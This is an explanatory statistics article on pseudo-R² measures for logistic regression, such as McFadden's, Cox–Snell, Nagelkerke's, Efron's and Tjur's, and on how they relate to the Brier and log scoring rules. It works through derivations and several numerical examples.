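# Pseudo-R² measures for probabilistic forecasts, and why they disagree with proper scoring rules

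## What a pseudo-R² measures and what a proper scoring rule measures

A pseudo-R² is an analogue of linear regression's R² for models that output probabilities. It usually ranges from 0, for a model no better than guessing the average, to 1, for a perfect model. Researchers report it most often for logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes such as default on a loan. There are several definitions, and they give different values for the same forecasts. UCLA's *FAQ*, a 2011 help page, reports pseudo-R²s from 0.273 to 0.519 for one logistic regression on 200 observations, excluding formulas that count correct classifications.

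Statisticians and weather forecasters also judge probabilities with scoring rules, formulas that turn a stated probability and the actual outcome into a penalty. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes the expected penalty. Whether a pseudo-R² is proper depends on which feature of the linear R² it copies.

### R² in linear regression

Linear regression predicts a quantity, say the price of a house, as a weighted sum of predictors such as floor area and age. Write yᵢ for the observed value in case i, ŷᵢ for the model's prediction and ȳ for the mean of the observed values. Least squares, the usual way of fitting the model, picks the weights that make the sum of squared errors Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² as small as possible. If the model includes a constant term, four descriptions of R² give the same number:

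- Share of variance: Σ(ŷᵢ − ȳ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², the variation of the predictions as a fraction of the variation of the outcomes.
- Error reduction: 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², the fraction of squared error that disappears when the model replaces the mean as the prediction for every case.
- Squared correlation: the square of the correlation between yᵢ and ŷᵢ.
- Likelihood form: 1 − (L₀/L₁)^(2/n), where n is the number of cases and a likelihood L is the probability (or probability density) that a model gives to all the observed outcomes together. L₁ belongs to the fitted model and L₀ to the null model, which has only the constant term.

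The agreement comes from a property of least squares. The total variation always splits like this:

Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² = Σ(ŷᵢ − ȳ)² + Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + 2Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)(ŷᵢ − ȳ)

Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with every predictor. Since ŷᵢ is a weighted sum of the predictors, the errors are also uncorrelated with ŷᵢ, and the last term is zero. The variation that the predictions don't account for then equals the squared error, so the share of variance equals the error reduction. The squared correlation equals the same fraction for the same reason. For the likelihood form, if the errors are normally distributed, a model's maximum likelihood is proportional to its sum of squared errors raised to the power −n/2. The exponent 2/n cancels that power, which leaves the ratio of the two sums.

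### What changes when the forecast is a probability

Now let yᵢ be 1 if an event happened and 0 if it did not, and let a probability pᵢ replace ŷᵢ. All four formulas still produce a number, but the last term of the split need not be zero. Logistic regression also leaves errors uncorrelated with the predictors, but its forecasts are an S-shaped function of the weighted sum, and errors that are uncorrelated with the predictors can still correlate with a curved function of them. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) writes out this leftover term and notes that the variance, error and correlation formulas are not equivalent in general for a logistic model. Unlike the other two, the error reduction can be negative.

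An invented example with ten cases shows how much the numbers can differ. The event happens in four of the five cases in the first group and one of the five in the second. One forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 to every case in the first group and 0.2 to every case in the second, which matches the frequencies exactly. A bolder forecaster gives 0.9 and 0.1.

| | Forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 | Forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 |
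|---|---|---|
| Share of variance | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Error reduction | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Squared correlation | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Likelihood form | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The more extreme forecasts are worse, because events given a probability of 0.9 happened only 80% of the time. The error reduction and the likelihood form both fall. The share of variance nearly doubles, only because the forecasts are further from the mean. The squared correlation does not change. *Prediction Accuracy Measures for a Nonlinear Model and for Right-Censored Time-to-Event Data* (2016) explains that a squared correlation describes the prediction after the best linear correction. Here that correction turns 0.9 back into 0.8 and 0.1 back into 0.2, but a patient whose doctor quotes a risk of 0.9 receives the uncorrected forecast.

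Efron's R², the error reduction applied to probabilities, does not always equal the squared correlation, although UCLA describes them as equal on its help page. The two are equal for the forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 but differ for 0.9 and 0.1, as Ding's leftover term predicts.

So each description of R² led to a different statistic. Efron's R² measures the reduction in squared error. The Cox–Snell R² uses the likelihood form, and Nagelkerke's R² rescales it so that its maximum is 1. McFadden's R² compares logarithms of likelihoods and, unlike the Cox–Snell R², does not reduce to the ordinary R² for a linear regression with normal errors. Tjur's R² compares the average forecast in cases where the event occurred with the average in cases where it did not.

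Li (2026), in *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias*, sorts most of these efforts into two families, one based on variance and the other on entropy. Entropy is information theory's measure of uncertainty, equal to −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) for an event of probability q. *A new goodness‐of‐fit measure for probit models* (2022) treats both as reasonable measures of uncertainty, each with its own R², but the same information can reduce them by different amounts. Learning that an event's probability is 0.1 rather than 0.5 cuts the variance q(1 − q) by 64%, from 0.25 to 0.09, but cuts the entropy by only 53%. Two R² measures can therefore disagree about forecasts that are exactly right without either measure being faulty.

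For a yes-or-no outcome, the probability determines the whole distribution. Li's objection that variance-based measures reflect only a model's mean prediction, and miss improvements in the rest of the distribution, therefore has little force here. UCLA raises a more relevant difference. Linear regression minimises squared error, the quantity R² is based on, whereas logistic regression maximises likelihood. That favours likelihood-based measures for describing the fit, but it matters much less to someone who only uses the forecasts.

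### The Brier score and the log score

A scoring rule starts from single forecasts. For a forecast p and an outcome y, the two most common rules are:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Log score = −ln p if the event happens, −ln(1 − p) if it does not

Lower is better for both, and a forecaster's overall score is the mean over all cases. A forecast of 0.8 scores as follows:

| | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
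| The event happens | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 |
| The event does not happen | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 |

The Brier and log scores differ most on confident mistakes. If a forecast gives an event probability 1 and the event does not happen, the forecast receives a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and an infinite log score. The mean log score is the negative log-likelihood divided by n, so a logistic regression that maximises the likelihood also minimises the mean log score on the cases used to fit it.

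The formal definition of properness, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules* gives it in the documentation of a software library, compares expected scores. Suppose the outcome follows a distribution G. A rule S is proper if the expected score of the forecast G is no higher than that of any other forecast F:

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y)

It is strictly proper if equality holds only for F = G. For example, a rule that only checks whether the forecast was on the right side of 0.5 is proper but not strictly proper. If the true probability is 0.8, forecasts of 0.51, 0.8 and 0.99 all have the same expected score. A forecaster does no worse by reporting 0.8, but has no reason to prefer it to 0.99.

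For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Let q be the true probability and p the forecast. The event happens with probability q and costs (1 − p)²; it fails to happen with probability 1 − q and costs p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the forecast. The term (p − q)² is zero at p = q and positive everywhere else, so only the true probability minimizes the expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper. The log score is also strictly proper, because its expected value, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), has slope (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it.

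A scoring rule can look plausible and still not be proper. If we replace the squared error with the absolute difference between p and y, the expected score becomes q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p. When q = 0.8, this score decreases as p increases, so it is lowest at p = 1. The expected penalty is 0.32 for an honest forecast of 0.8 but only 0.20 for a false claim of certainty.

Jordan, Krüger and Lerch (2018), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules*, stress that scoring rules are meant to help decide which of two models forecasts better, and that checking whether a single model suits its data is a separate task. According to scoringrules, the ranking of competing forecasters generally depends on which proper rule is used, because two proper rules can weigh the same errors differently.

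### From a score to a skill score

The formula (p − q)² + q(1 − q) also shows why a raw Brier score is hard to interpret. Much of the score depends on how predictable the events are, which the forecaster can't control. In *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, Hoessly (2025) calculates that a forecast error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability, while a rise in the true probability from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.07, even when the forecasts are perfect. In his simulations with 1,000 cases, forecasts equal to the true risks had a median Brier score of 0.168 in one population, while forecasts 0.1 too high had a median of 0.064 in another.

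A partial remedy is to compare the model with a simple alternative on the same cases. The base rate is the share of cases in which the event happened, in a stated set of cases. The reference forecast is the simple forecast that serves as the yardstick, and most often it gives the base rate to every case. Its Brier score is ȳ − ȳ²: 0.25 if half the cases have the event, but only 0.09 if a tenth do. The skill score then expresses the model's improvement as a fraction:

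Skill score = 1 − (mean score of the model) / (mean score of the reference forecast)

The honest forecaster in the ten-case example has a mean Brier score of 0.16. The base rate there is 0.5, and a reference forecast of 0.5 for every case scores 0.25, so the Brier skill score, which is the proportional reduction in error, is 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. Efron's R² is the Brier skill score with the sample base rate as its reference, and McFadden's R² is the equivalent skill score for the log score. When models are evaluated on the same cases against the same reference, a skill score ranks them in the same order as the underlying score. But the reference's score usually depends on the outcomes too, which can make the skill score improper and so give a forecaster an incentive to report probabilities they don't believe.

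### Three questions for one number

People use a pseudo-R² to judge whether a model fits its data, whether its probabilities are right, and whether it separates cases with the event from cases without it. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Fit describes how well a model matches the in-sample cases, those used to build it. A model flexible enough to match them exactly can assign a probability of 1 to every event and 0 to every non-event, which gives a Brier score of 0 and an Efron's R² of 1. Hoessly treats a Brier score of 0 as a warning sign of overfitting or error, because real risks are rarely 0% or 100%. Ding likewise notes that in linear regression, errors on the fitting data make predictions look more accurate than they are. Only out-of-sample cases, which were not used to build the model, show how well it forecasts.

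Forecast probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the events occur. Nobody can observe one patient's true risk, so we have to check calibration in groups. Among patients given a probability of 0.8, about 80% should have the event. Comparing the average forecast with the base rate is not enough. The bold forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.5, which equals the base rate, but they are wrong in both groups.

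Separation, also called discrimination, is the ability of forecasts to distinguish cases with the event from cases without it. Forecasting the base rate for every case is well calibrated on the sample that supplied the rate, but has no discrimination. Changing calibrated forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.9 and 0.1 worsens calibration but leaves the ranking of the cases unchanged. Sometimes the cases differ little in risk. If half of all patients have a true risk of 0.08 and the other half 0.12, a model that predicts every risk exactly has an expected Brier score only about 0.4% below that of the base rate.

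Proper scores, and pseudo-R²s that only rescale them, respond to both calibration and discrimination. Other pseudo-R²s, such as the share of variance in the ten-case example, can rise as the forecasts get worse. The thesis to test for each measure is that this difference explains the most serious disagreements between pseudo-R²s and proper scoring rules, and that rescaling even a proper score adds problems that come from the reference forecast, the base rate and the reuse of the fitting data.

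## Computing the measures based on likelihood: McFadden, Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke

McFadden's R², the Cox–Snell R² and Nagelkerke's R² all compare the likelihood of the fitted model, L₁, with that of the null model, L₀. A likelihood is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to the observed outcomes, so it is tiny for any sizeable data set, and software prints its natural logarithm instead.

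Write S₁ for the model's mean log score, −ln L₁/n. The null model gives every case the base rate ȳ, so its own mean log score depends on nothing else:

H₀ = −ȳ ln ȳ − (1 − ȳ) ln(1 − ȳ)

This is the entropy of the base rate in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. It is 0.693 at a base rate of 0.5 and falls towards 0 as the event becomes very rare or very common.

The worked example on UCLA's help page is a logistic regression that predicts which of 200 students scored at least 60 in writing from their sex, reading score and science score. The model's log-likelihood is −80.118 and the null model's is −115.644. Dividing each by −200 gives S₁ = 0.401 and H₀ = 0.578.

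### McFadden's R²

Daniel McFadden, an economist who modelled choices such as how to travel, introduced his measure in a 1974 chapter on such models. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, presents it as an index of "proportion of variance explained", with the quotation marks in the original. The formula is:

McFadden's R² = 1 − ln L₁ / ln L₀ = 1 − S₁/H₀

The second form follows because n and the minus sign cancel, and it is the skill score of the log score. For the students it equals 1 − 80.118/115.644 = 0.307, so the model's mean log score is 30.7% lower than the null model's.

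For a fitted model, the ratio ln L₁/ln L₀ lies between 0 and 1 even though ln L₁ is the larger logarithm, because both logarithms are negative and ln L₁ is closer to zero.

A model that gave probability 1 to everything that happened would have a likelihood of 1 and a log-likelihood of 0, so the most any model can gain in log-likelihood over the null model is −ln L₀. Veall and Zimmermann (1996), in *Pseudo-R2 Measures for Some Common Limited Dependent Variable Models*, interpret McFadden's R² as the gain achieved divided by this maximum. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes McFadden's R² equals an R² based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Interpreting McFadden's R² as a share of the maximum gain requires a maximum log-likelihood of 0, which probability densities don't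 have.

### The Cox–Snell R²

Several researchers proposed the Cox–Snell R². RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistical language R, credits it to a 1983 econometrics book by Maddala, then to Cox and Snell in 1989 and, apparently independently, to Magee in 1990. Cox and Snell proposed it in an exercise, according to *Pseudo-R² statistics under complex sampling* (2017). Allison (2013), in *What's the Best R-Squared for Logistic Regression?*, traces it to a 1970 paper by Cragg and Uhler on the demand for cars.

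The idea is to take the likelihood form of R², which equals the ordinary R² in a linear regression with normal errors, and apply it where that equality no longer holds. Logistic regression also has an L₀ and an L₁, so nothing prevents us from using the same expression there:

Cox–Snell R² = 1 − (L₀/L₁)^(2/n) = 1 − exp(−2(H₀ − S₁))

McFadden's R² depends on the ratio of the two mean log scores, while the Cox–Snell R² depends on their difference. For the students the difference is 0.178, so the Cox–Snell R² is 1 − exp(−2 × 0.178) = 0.299.

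The nth root of a likelihood is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the observed outcomes. In the student example, this mean rises from 0.561 under the null model to 0.670 under the fitted one. The Cox–Snell R² is therefore 1 − (0.561/0.670)², or about 0.30. Menard, in *Applied Logistic Regression Analysis*, accordingly calls the measure the "geometric mean squared improvement per observation".

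### The ceiling and Nagelkerke's correction

A perfect model has S₁ = 0, but its Cox–Snell R² is only 1 − exp(−2H₀), which is less than 1 because probabilities cannot exceed 1. In linear regression the upper limit is 1, because the density grows without limit as the errors shrink to zero.

Li interprets N₀ = exp(H₀) as the number of equally likely outcomes that would be as uncertain as the null model's forecast. For a base rate of 0.5 it is 2, as with a fair coin. N₁ = exp(S₁) is the corresponding number for the model, and it is 1 for a perfect model. The Cox–Snell R² equals 1 − N₁²/N₀², so its maximum at a base rate of 0.5 is 1 − 1²/2² = 0.75. At a base rate of 0.1, N₀ is only 1.38, so there is less uncertainty to remove and the maximum drops to 0.478.

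Nagelkerke (1991), in *A note on a general definition of the coefficient of determination*, a two-page paper, modified the definition to allow for discrete outcomes. The modification divides by the ceiling:

Nagelkerke's R² = [1 − (L₀/L₁)^(2/n)] / [1 − L₀^(2/n)]

Veall and Zimmermann credit the same normalization to Cragg and Uhler's 1970 paper, which is why some programs print both names. For the students, the maximum Cox–Snell R² is 0.685, so Nagelkerke's R² is 0.299/0.685 = 0.436.

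Nagelkerke's R² is zero for any model that fails to improve on its null model, whatever the base rate, because the numerator is zero when L₁ equals L₀. UCLA's page is mistaken in warning that two such models will have different values.

### Converting one measure into another

The definition of McFadden's R² can be rearranged as H₀ − S₁ = H₀ × McFadden's R². Putting this into the Cox–Snell formula gives the conversion:

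Cox–Snell R² = 1 − exp(−2 · H₀ · McFadden's R²)

Ernest Shtatland posted an equivalent formula in a comment on Allison's article. To go the other way, McFadden's R² = −ln(1 − Cox–Snell R²)/(2H₀). Anyone who knows the base rate and one of the three measures can therefore work out the other two. Here is what a McFadden's R² of 0.2 becomes at three base rates:

| Base rate | H₀ | Cox–Snell ceiling | Cox–Snell R² | Nagelkerke's R² |
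|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.750 | 0.242 | 0.323 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.478 | 0.122 | 0.255 |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 0.106 | 0.022 | 0.209 |

A 20% reduction in the log score can give a Cox–Snell R² of 0.24 or 0.02, depending on the base rate. Nagelkerke's R² varies much less, and approaches McFadden's as the event becomes rarer. For a model that beats the base rate, it is never below McFadden's, because it is a concave function of McFadden's R² and the two are equal at 0 and 1. The gap is widest at a base rate of 0.5, where it reaches 0.17 for a McFadden's R² of about 0.44.

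Allison noticed from personal observation that McFadden's R² tends to be a little smaller than the Cox–Snell R² when the base rate is near 0.5, and larger when it is near 0 or 1. The conversion between the two measures explains this pattern. At a base rate of 0.5, the Cox–Snell R² is 1 − 4^(−McFadden's R²), which is larger than McFadden's R² until both reach 0.5. For weak models, the order switches at base rates of about 0.2 and 0.8, where 2H₀ is 1.

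The conversion is useful for planning studies, because researchers must guess a prediction model's Cox–Snell R² to work out how many patients they need, and earlier papers may have reported a different measure. If no earlier estimate is available, *Minimum Sample Size for Developing a Multivariable Prediction Model* (2022) suggests a conservative Cox–Snell R² of 15% of its maximum possible value, which is equivalent to a Nagelkerke's R² of 0.15. For a yes-or-no outcome with a base rate of 0.1, this gives a Cox–Snell R² of 0.15 × 0.478 = 0.072.

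When models are compared on the same cases and against the same reference forecast, H₀ is constant. Each of the three measures then rises whenever S₁ falls, so all three rank the models exactly as the mean log score does. Adding a mathematics score to the students' model lowers the mean log score from 0.401 to 0.368. McFadden's R² rises from 0.307 to 0.363, the Cox–Snell R² from 0.299 to 0.343 and Nagelkerke's R² from 0.436 to 0.500. The bolder forecasts in the earlier ten-case example, which lowered the Cox–Snell R², also lower McFadden's R² from 0.28 to 0.21 and Nagelkerke's from 0.43 to 0.34.

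This agreement doesn't extend to models of different data sets, because their base rates may differ. It also doesn't protect against overfitting, because none of the three measures can fall in-sample when an analyst adds a predictor, even a useless one.

### An example: married women in the labour force

Allison fits a logistic regression to data on 753 married women from a 1987 study by Mroz. The model uses six predictors of whether a woman was in the labour force: her number of children under six, her age, her education, her work experience, her husband's wage and whether she lived in a city. Allison reports a McFadden R² of 0.208, a Cox–Snell R² of 0.248 and a Nagelkerke R² of 0.332.

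To get from the first number to the others we need the base rate. Allison doesn't state it, but he gives the mean forecast for women in the labour force, 0.680, and for the rest, 0.422 (the difference, 0.258, is Tjur's R²). A logistic regression with a constant term has a mean forecast equal to the base rate, so:

ȳ = 0.680ȳ + 0.422(1 − ȳ)

The solution is ȳ = 0.422/0.742 = 0.569. Even allowing for rounding in the two means, the only whole number of women that fits is 428 out of 753. The rest is arithmetic:

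- Entropy of the base rate: H₀ = 0.6838.
- Cox–Snell R²: 1 − exp(−2 × 0.6838 × 0.208) = 0.2476.
- Ceiling: 1 − exp(−2 × 0.6838) = 0.7453.
- Nagelkerke's R²: 0.2476/0.7453 = 0.332.

Both match Allison's output. All three values measure the same improvement, a fall in the mean log score from 0.684 to 0.542. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the observed outcomes was 0.505 for the null model and 0.582 for the fitted model.

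The 2013 article is the better source for reproducing these figures. Allison used the data again in a 2014 conference paper, but the file analysed there lacks two of the original observations, according to Statistical Horizons' *Unpublished Papers*.

### Which of the three to prefer

*A Modification of McFadden's R² for Binary and Ordinal Response Models* (2022) describes an intense, decades-long debate over whether to use a pseudo-R² and, if so, which one. Choosing among McFadden, Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke changes how good the best model appears on a given set of cases, but not which model scores highest.

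Menard recommends McFadden's R², mainly because it is the proportional reduction in the quantity that logistic regression minimizes, just as the ordinary R² is in linear regression. Allison had for years recommended the Cox–Snell R² because its formula gives the ordinary R² when applied to linear regression, while McFadden's does not. Both analogies to linear regression are sound, so they don't help much in choosing between the measures.

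Menard also objects that the Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke measures depend on the sample size as well as on the likelihood. This seems wrong, or at least misleading. The n in their formulas only turns the total log-likelihood into an average, so duplicating every case in the data would leave all three measures unchanged. He also prefers McFadden's R² because it works for outcomes with more than two categories. That is an advantage over some variance-based measures, but not over Cox–Snell, which Allison considers just as easy to extend to such outcomes.

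His argument about the base rate is better. Menard says that McFadden's R² is insensitive to it, while the other two increase as the base rate rises towards 0.5. Smith and McKenna (2013), in *A Comparison of Logistic Regression Pseudo R2 Indices*, tested this by simulation. They drew samples of 200 cases with four predictors and a continuous outcome, then turned the outcome into yes or no by cutting it at different points. The relationship between the predictors and the continuous outcome stayed the same and only the base rate changed. These are the mean values at the two extremes:

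| | Base rate 0.1 | Base rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| McFadden's R² | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Cox–Snell R² | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Nagelkerke's R² | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The Cox–Snell R² loses over 40% of its value when the event is rare. McFadden's and Nagelkerke's appear about equally stable, but a base rate of 0.1 leaves only 20 events in a sample of 200, which four predictors can easily overfit. Overfitting probably explains the rise in McFadden's R² to 0.32, since a version with a penalty for the number of predictors averaged 0.25 at every base rate. It would also have raised Nagelkerke's R² at the low base rate. Menard's claim is therefore fairly well supported, at least for this way of changing the base rate.

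The sampling design can produce the same distortion. In a case–control study, researchers recruit people with a disease and a comparison group without it, so the disease is far more common in the sample than in the population. *Pseudo-R² statistics under complex sampling* shows that the Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke measures are then systematically larger than in a cohort or cross-sectional sample, even when weighting the data to match the population would barely change the fitted regression.

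Allison gave up the Cox–Snell R² because of its ceiling, which he calls "deeply unsettling" for anyone who wants a measure that behaves like the linear R². He also rejects Nagelkerke's correction as "purely ad hoc" and apt to give misleadingly high values. Neither objection is decisive. The correction can be interpreted using Li's equivalent numbers of outcomes, N. If uncertainty is measured by N², Nagelkerke's R² is the share of the removable uncertainty that the model removes, (N₀² − N₁²)/(N₀² − 1). McFadden's R² is the same kind of fraction with ln N in place of N², so the correction is no more arbitrary than the choice between these two scales.

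Whether the values are too high depends on what they are compared with. Allison compares them with a linear regression fitted directly to the zeros and ones. Efron's R², which measures squared error on that same scale, averaged 0.31 across all of Smith and McKenna's samples, and Nagelkerke's averaged 0.40. But a linear regression on the original continuous outcome had an average R² of 0.47. By that standard Nagelkerke's R² is too low, and McFadden's (0.29) and Cox–Snell's (0.26) are lower still. In Veall and Zimmermann's simulations, Nagelkerke's R² was also closer than McFadden's to the R² of the underlying continuous variable. This is a reasonable argument for the correction if such a variable exists, as when a survey records only whether income exceeds $50,000, but it is harder to apply to an event like a death.

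Allison eventually moved to McFadden's R² "with some reluctance", while leaning towards Tjur's. In *Measures of Fit for Logistic Regression*, Allison (2014) again finds those two more attractive than the measures SAS offered for logistic regression. Harrell (2003), by contrast, told a mailing list in *how to calculate Rsquare* that the fitting functions in his Design package for R compute Nagelkerke's corrected measure. McFadden's R² has an advantage for judging probability forecasts because it is already a skill score. A value of 0.208 means a log score 20.8% lower than the base rate's, whereas the Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke measures can't be interpreted as directly.

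### What software prints

A paper that reports "the pseudo-R²" without naming it has usually copied whatever the authors' software printed. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows output from statsmodels, a Python library, in which the label "Pseudo R-squ." means McFadden's R². SAS's *Generalized Coefficient of Determination* documents a table that labels the Cox–Snell R² simply "RSquare", without even the "pseudo". Programs change, but descriptions from various years show how little the labels can be relied on:

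| Program | Measure for a yes-or-no outcome | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Stata (1995) | McFadden's | Veall and Zimmermann |
| statsmodels | McFadden's, as "Pseudo R-squ." | *Quantitative Methods in Finance* |
| SAS, logistic procedure | Cox–Snell, as "RSquare"; Nagelkerke's, as "Max-rescaled RSquare" | SAS |
| SPSS, binary logistic procedure | Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke's | Menard |
| R, glm function | None | *Linear Model and Extensions* |
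| R, lrm function | Nagelkerke's | Harrell |

If the output includes both log-likelihoods, a reader can work out which measure it reports with a short calculation. The statsmodels example predicts default from wages in 30,000 cases, using a probit model, a close relative of logistic regression. The log-likelihoods are −7,106.7 for the model and −15,853 for the null model. McFadden's R² is therefore 1 − 7,106.7/15,853 = 0.5517, which matches the printed value. The same log-likelihoods give a Cox–Snell R² of 0.44 and a Nagelkerke R² of 0.68. Someone who saw 0.55 in one paper and 0.68 in another could easily conclude that the second model was better, even if both papers had fitted the same model to the same data.

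## Computing the measures based on squared error, separation and latent variance

McFadden's, Cox–Snell and Nagelkerke's R² all come from the same two mean log scores. The other common pseudo-R²s start from the forecasts themselves and have less in common. Six invented rain forecasts are enough to compute them by hand:

| Day | Rain (y) | Forecast (p) | (y − p)² | (p − ȳ)² | (y − ȳ)(p − ȳ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
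| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Sum | 3 | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

It rained on three of the six days, so the base rate ȳ is 0.5 and Σ(y − ȳ)² is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5.

### Efron's R², the variance ratio and the squared correlation

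The statistician Bradley Efron proposed his measure in 1978. It applies the error-reduction form of the linear R² to probabilities:

Efron's R² = 1 − Σ(y − p)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

For the six days, the squared-error measure is 1 − 0.90/1.5 = 0.40. Dividing the numerator and denominator by n = 6 gives the Brier score of the forecasts, 0.15, and the Brier score of the base rate, ȳ(1 − ȳ) = 0.25, so the measure is a Brier skill score.

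Efron's R² is negative whenever the forecasts have a worse Brier score than the base rate. Hoessly calls it a misconception that reasonable forecasts can't produce a negative value. In a small sample, they can do so by chance.

The variance ratio applies the share-of-variance form instead:

V = Σ(p − ȳ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here V is 0.40/1.5 = 0.27. It measures how widely the forecasts spread around the base rate, and the outcomes affect it only through that base rate.

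The squared correlation of forecast and outcome, with p̄ for the mean forecast, is

[Σ(y − ȳ)(p − p̄)]² / [Σ(y − ȳ)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

The mean forecast for the six days is 0.5, the same as the base rate, so the squared correlation is 0.50²/(1.5 × 0.40) = 0.42.

### Tjur's R²

Tjur (2009), in *Coefficients of Determination in Logistic Regression Models*, proposed using the mean forecast in cases with the event minus the mean forecast in cases without it, which involves no squaring. The forecasts average 2.0/3 = 0.67 on the rainy days and 1.0/3 = 0.33 on the dry days, so Tjur's R² is 0.33. Tjur called this measure the coefficient of discrimination, and medical researchers also call it the discrimination slope. The difference between two models' slopes is their integrated discrimination improvement.

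The Dutch econometrician J. S. Cramer had the same measure a decade earlier, as Ernest Shtatland pointed out in a comment on Allison's article. Cramer (1998), in *Predictive Performance of the Binary Logit Model in Unbalanced Samples*, came to it from a practical problem: a fitted logistic regression always gives the rarer outcome lower probabilities, on average, than the commoner one. The size of this effect follows from the model's mean forecast being equal to the base rate. If D is Tjur's R², the mean forecast is ȳ + (1 − ȳ)D for cases with the event and ȳ − ȳD for the others. The average probability assigned to what actually happened is then lower for events than for non-events by

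(1 − 2ȳ)(1 − D)

The gap disappears only if the two outcomes are equally common or the model is perfect.

Tjur's example is a logistic regression that predicts low birth weight from the mother's age, weight, race and smoking, fitted to births at a hospital in Massachusetts. SAS reproduces it in a usage note. The mean forecast is 0.3784 for the babies with low birth weight and 0.2821 for the rest, and Tjur's R² is 0.0962. These two means imply a base rate of 0.312. The model gave the actual outcome an average probability of 0.38 when the baby's weight was low and 0.72 when it was not. The difference of 0.34 matches the formula.

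SAS reports a Cox–Snell R² of 0.101 and a Nagelkerke R² of 0.142 for the same model, which together with the base rate imply a McFadden R² of 0.086. It also reports a concordance index of 0.684, the probability that a randomly chosen baby with low birth weight received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen baby without it. Guessing would give 0.5. The concordance index depends only on the order of the forecasts, whereas Tjur's R² depends on the distance between them. A model can therefore put most pairs in the right order and still have a low Tjur's R² if its forecasts for the two groups are close together.

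*Summary measures of predictive power associated with logistic regression models* describes Tjur's R² as a measure of separation between known states, such as diagnoses confirmed by a definitive test. This description is accurate, but it also points to a limitation. A patient given a forecast wants to know how often the outcome follows, which Tjur's R² doesn't measure because it averages the forecasts for each outcome.

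Allison likes the measure because it is intuitive and easy to calculate. He raises one possible objection, that adding a predictor to a logistic regression could lower it, because the fitting procedure maximizes the likelihood, not the separation. The same is true of Efron's R². Allison answers with the statistician Tarald Kvålseth's argument that a measure not tied to one fitting method can fairly compare different kinds of models, such as a logistic regression and a classification tree. That argument seems right for judging forecasts.

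Shtatland's comment also says that Tjur's R² doesn't depend on the base rate, which is wrong under the most natural interpretation. If two equally large groups have risks of 2/3 and 1/3, the odds of the event are four times as high in the first group, and a model that forecasts both risks exactly has a Tjur's R² of 0.11. If the risks are 0.016 and 0.004, the odds still differ by a factor of about four, but the model's Tjur's R² is only 0.004.

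Sampling error also affects the measures. Another reader of Allison's article drew 1,000 samples of 540 from a register of 26,442 apartments for sale in Finland, and used size and age to predict which had a sauna. Tjur's R² ranged from 0.15 to 0.45 across the samples.

### How the four measures are related

Two exact equations connect Tjur's R² with the three measures that use squares. *Linear Model and Extensions* sets them as an exercise and credits Tjur with the discussion behind them. Both follow from rewriting Tjur's R² as a covariance.

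The deviations y − ȳ sum to zero, so subtracting ȳ from every forecast doesn't change the sum Σ(y − ȳ)p. In that sum, each event has weight 1 − ȳ and each non-event has weight −ȳ. There are nȳ events and n(1 − ȳ) non-events, so

Σ(y − ȳ)(p − ȳ) = nȳ(1 − ȳ) × (mean forecast for events − mean forecast for non-events)

Since nȳ(1 − ȳ) is also Σ(y − ȳ)², dividing by it gives

Tjur's R² = Σ(y − ȳ)(p − ȳ) / Σ(y − ȳ)² = Cov(p, y) / Var(y)

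Tjur's R² is the slope of a linear regression of the forecasts on the outcomes. For the six days, the slope is 0.50/1.5 = 0.33, as before.

Now write each error as y − p = (y − ȳ) − (p − ȳ) and square it:

Σ(y − p)² = Σ(y − ȳ)² − 2Σ(y − ȳ)(p − ȳ) + Σ(p − ȳ)²

Dividing by Σ(y − ȳ)² turns the left side into 1 − Efron's R² and the right side into 1 − 2 × Tjur's R² + V. Rearranging gives

Tjur's R² = (Efron's R² + V) / 2

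Brier skill score = 2 × Tjur's R² − V

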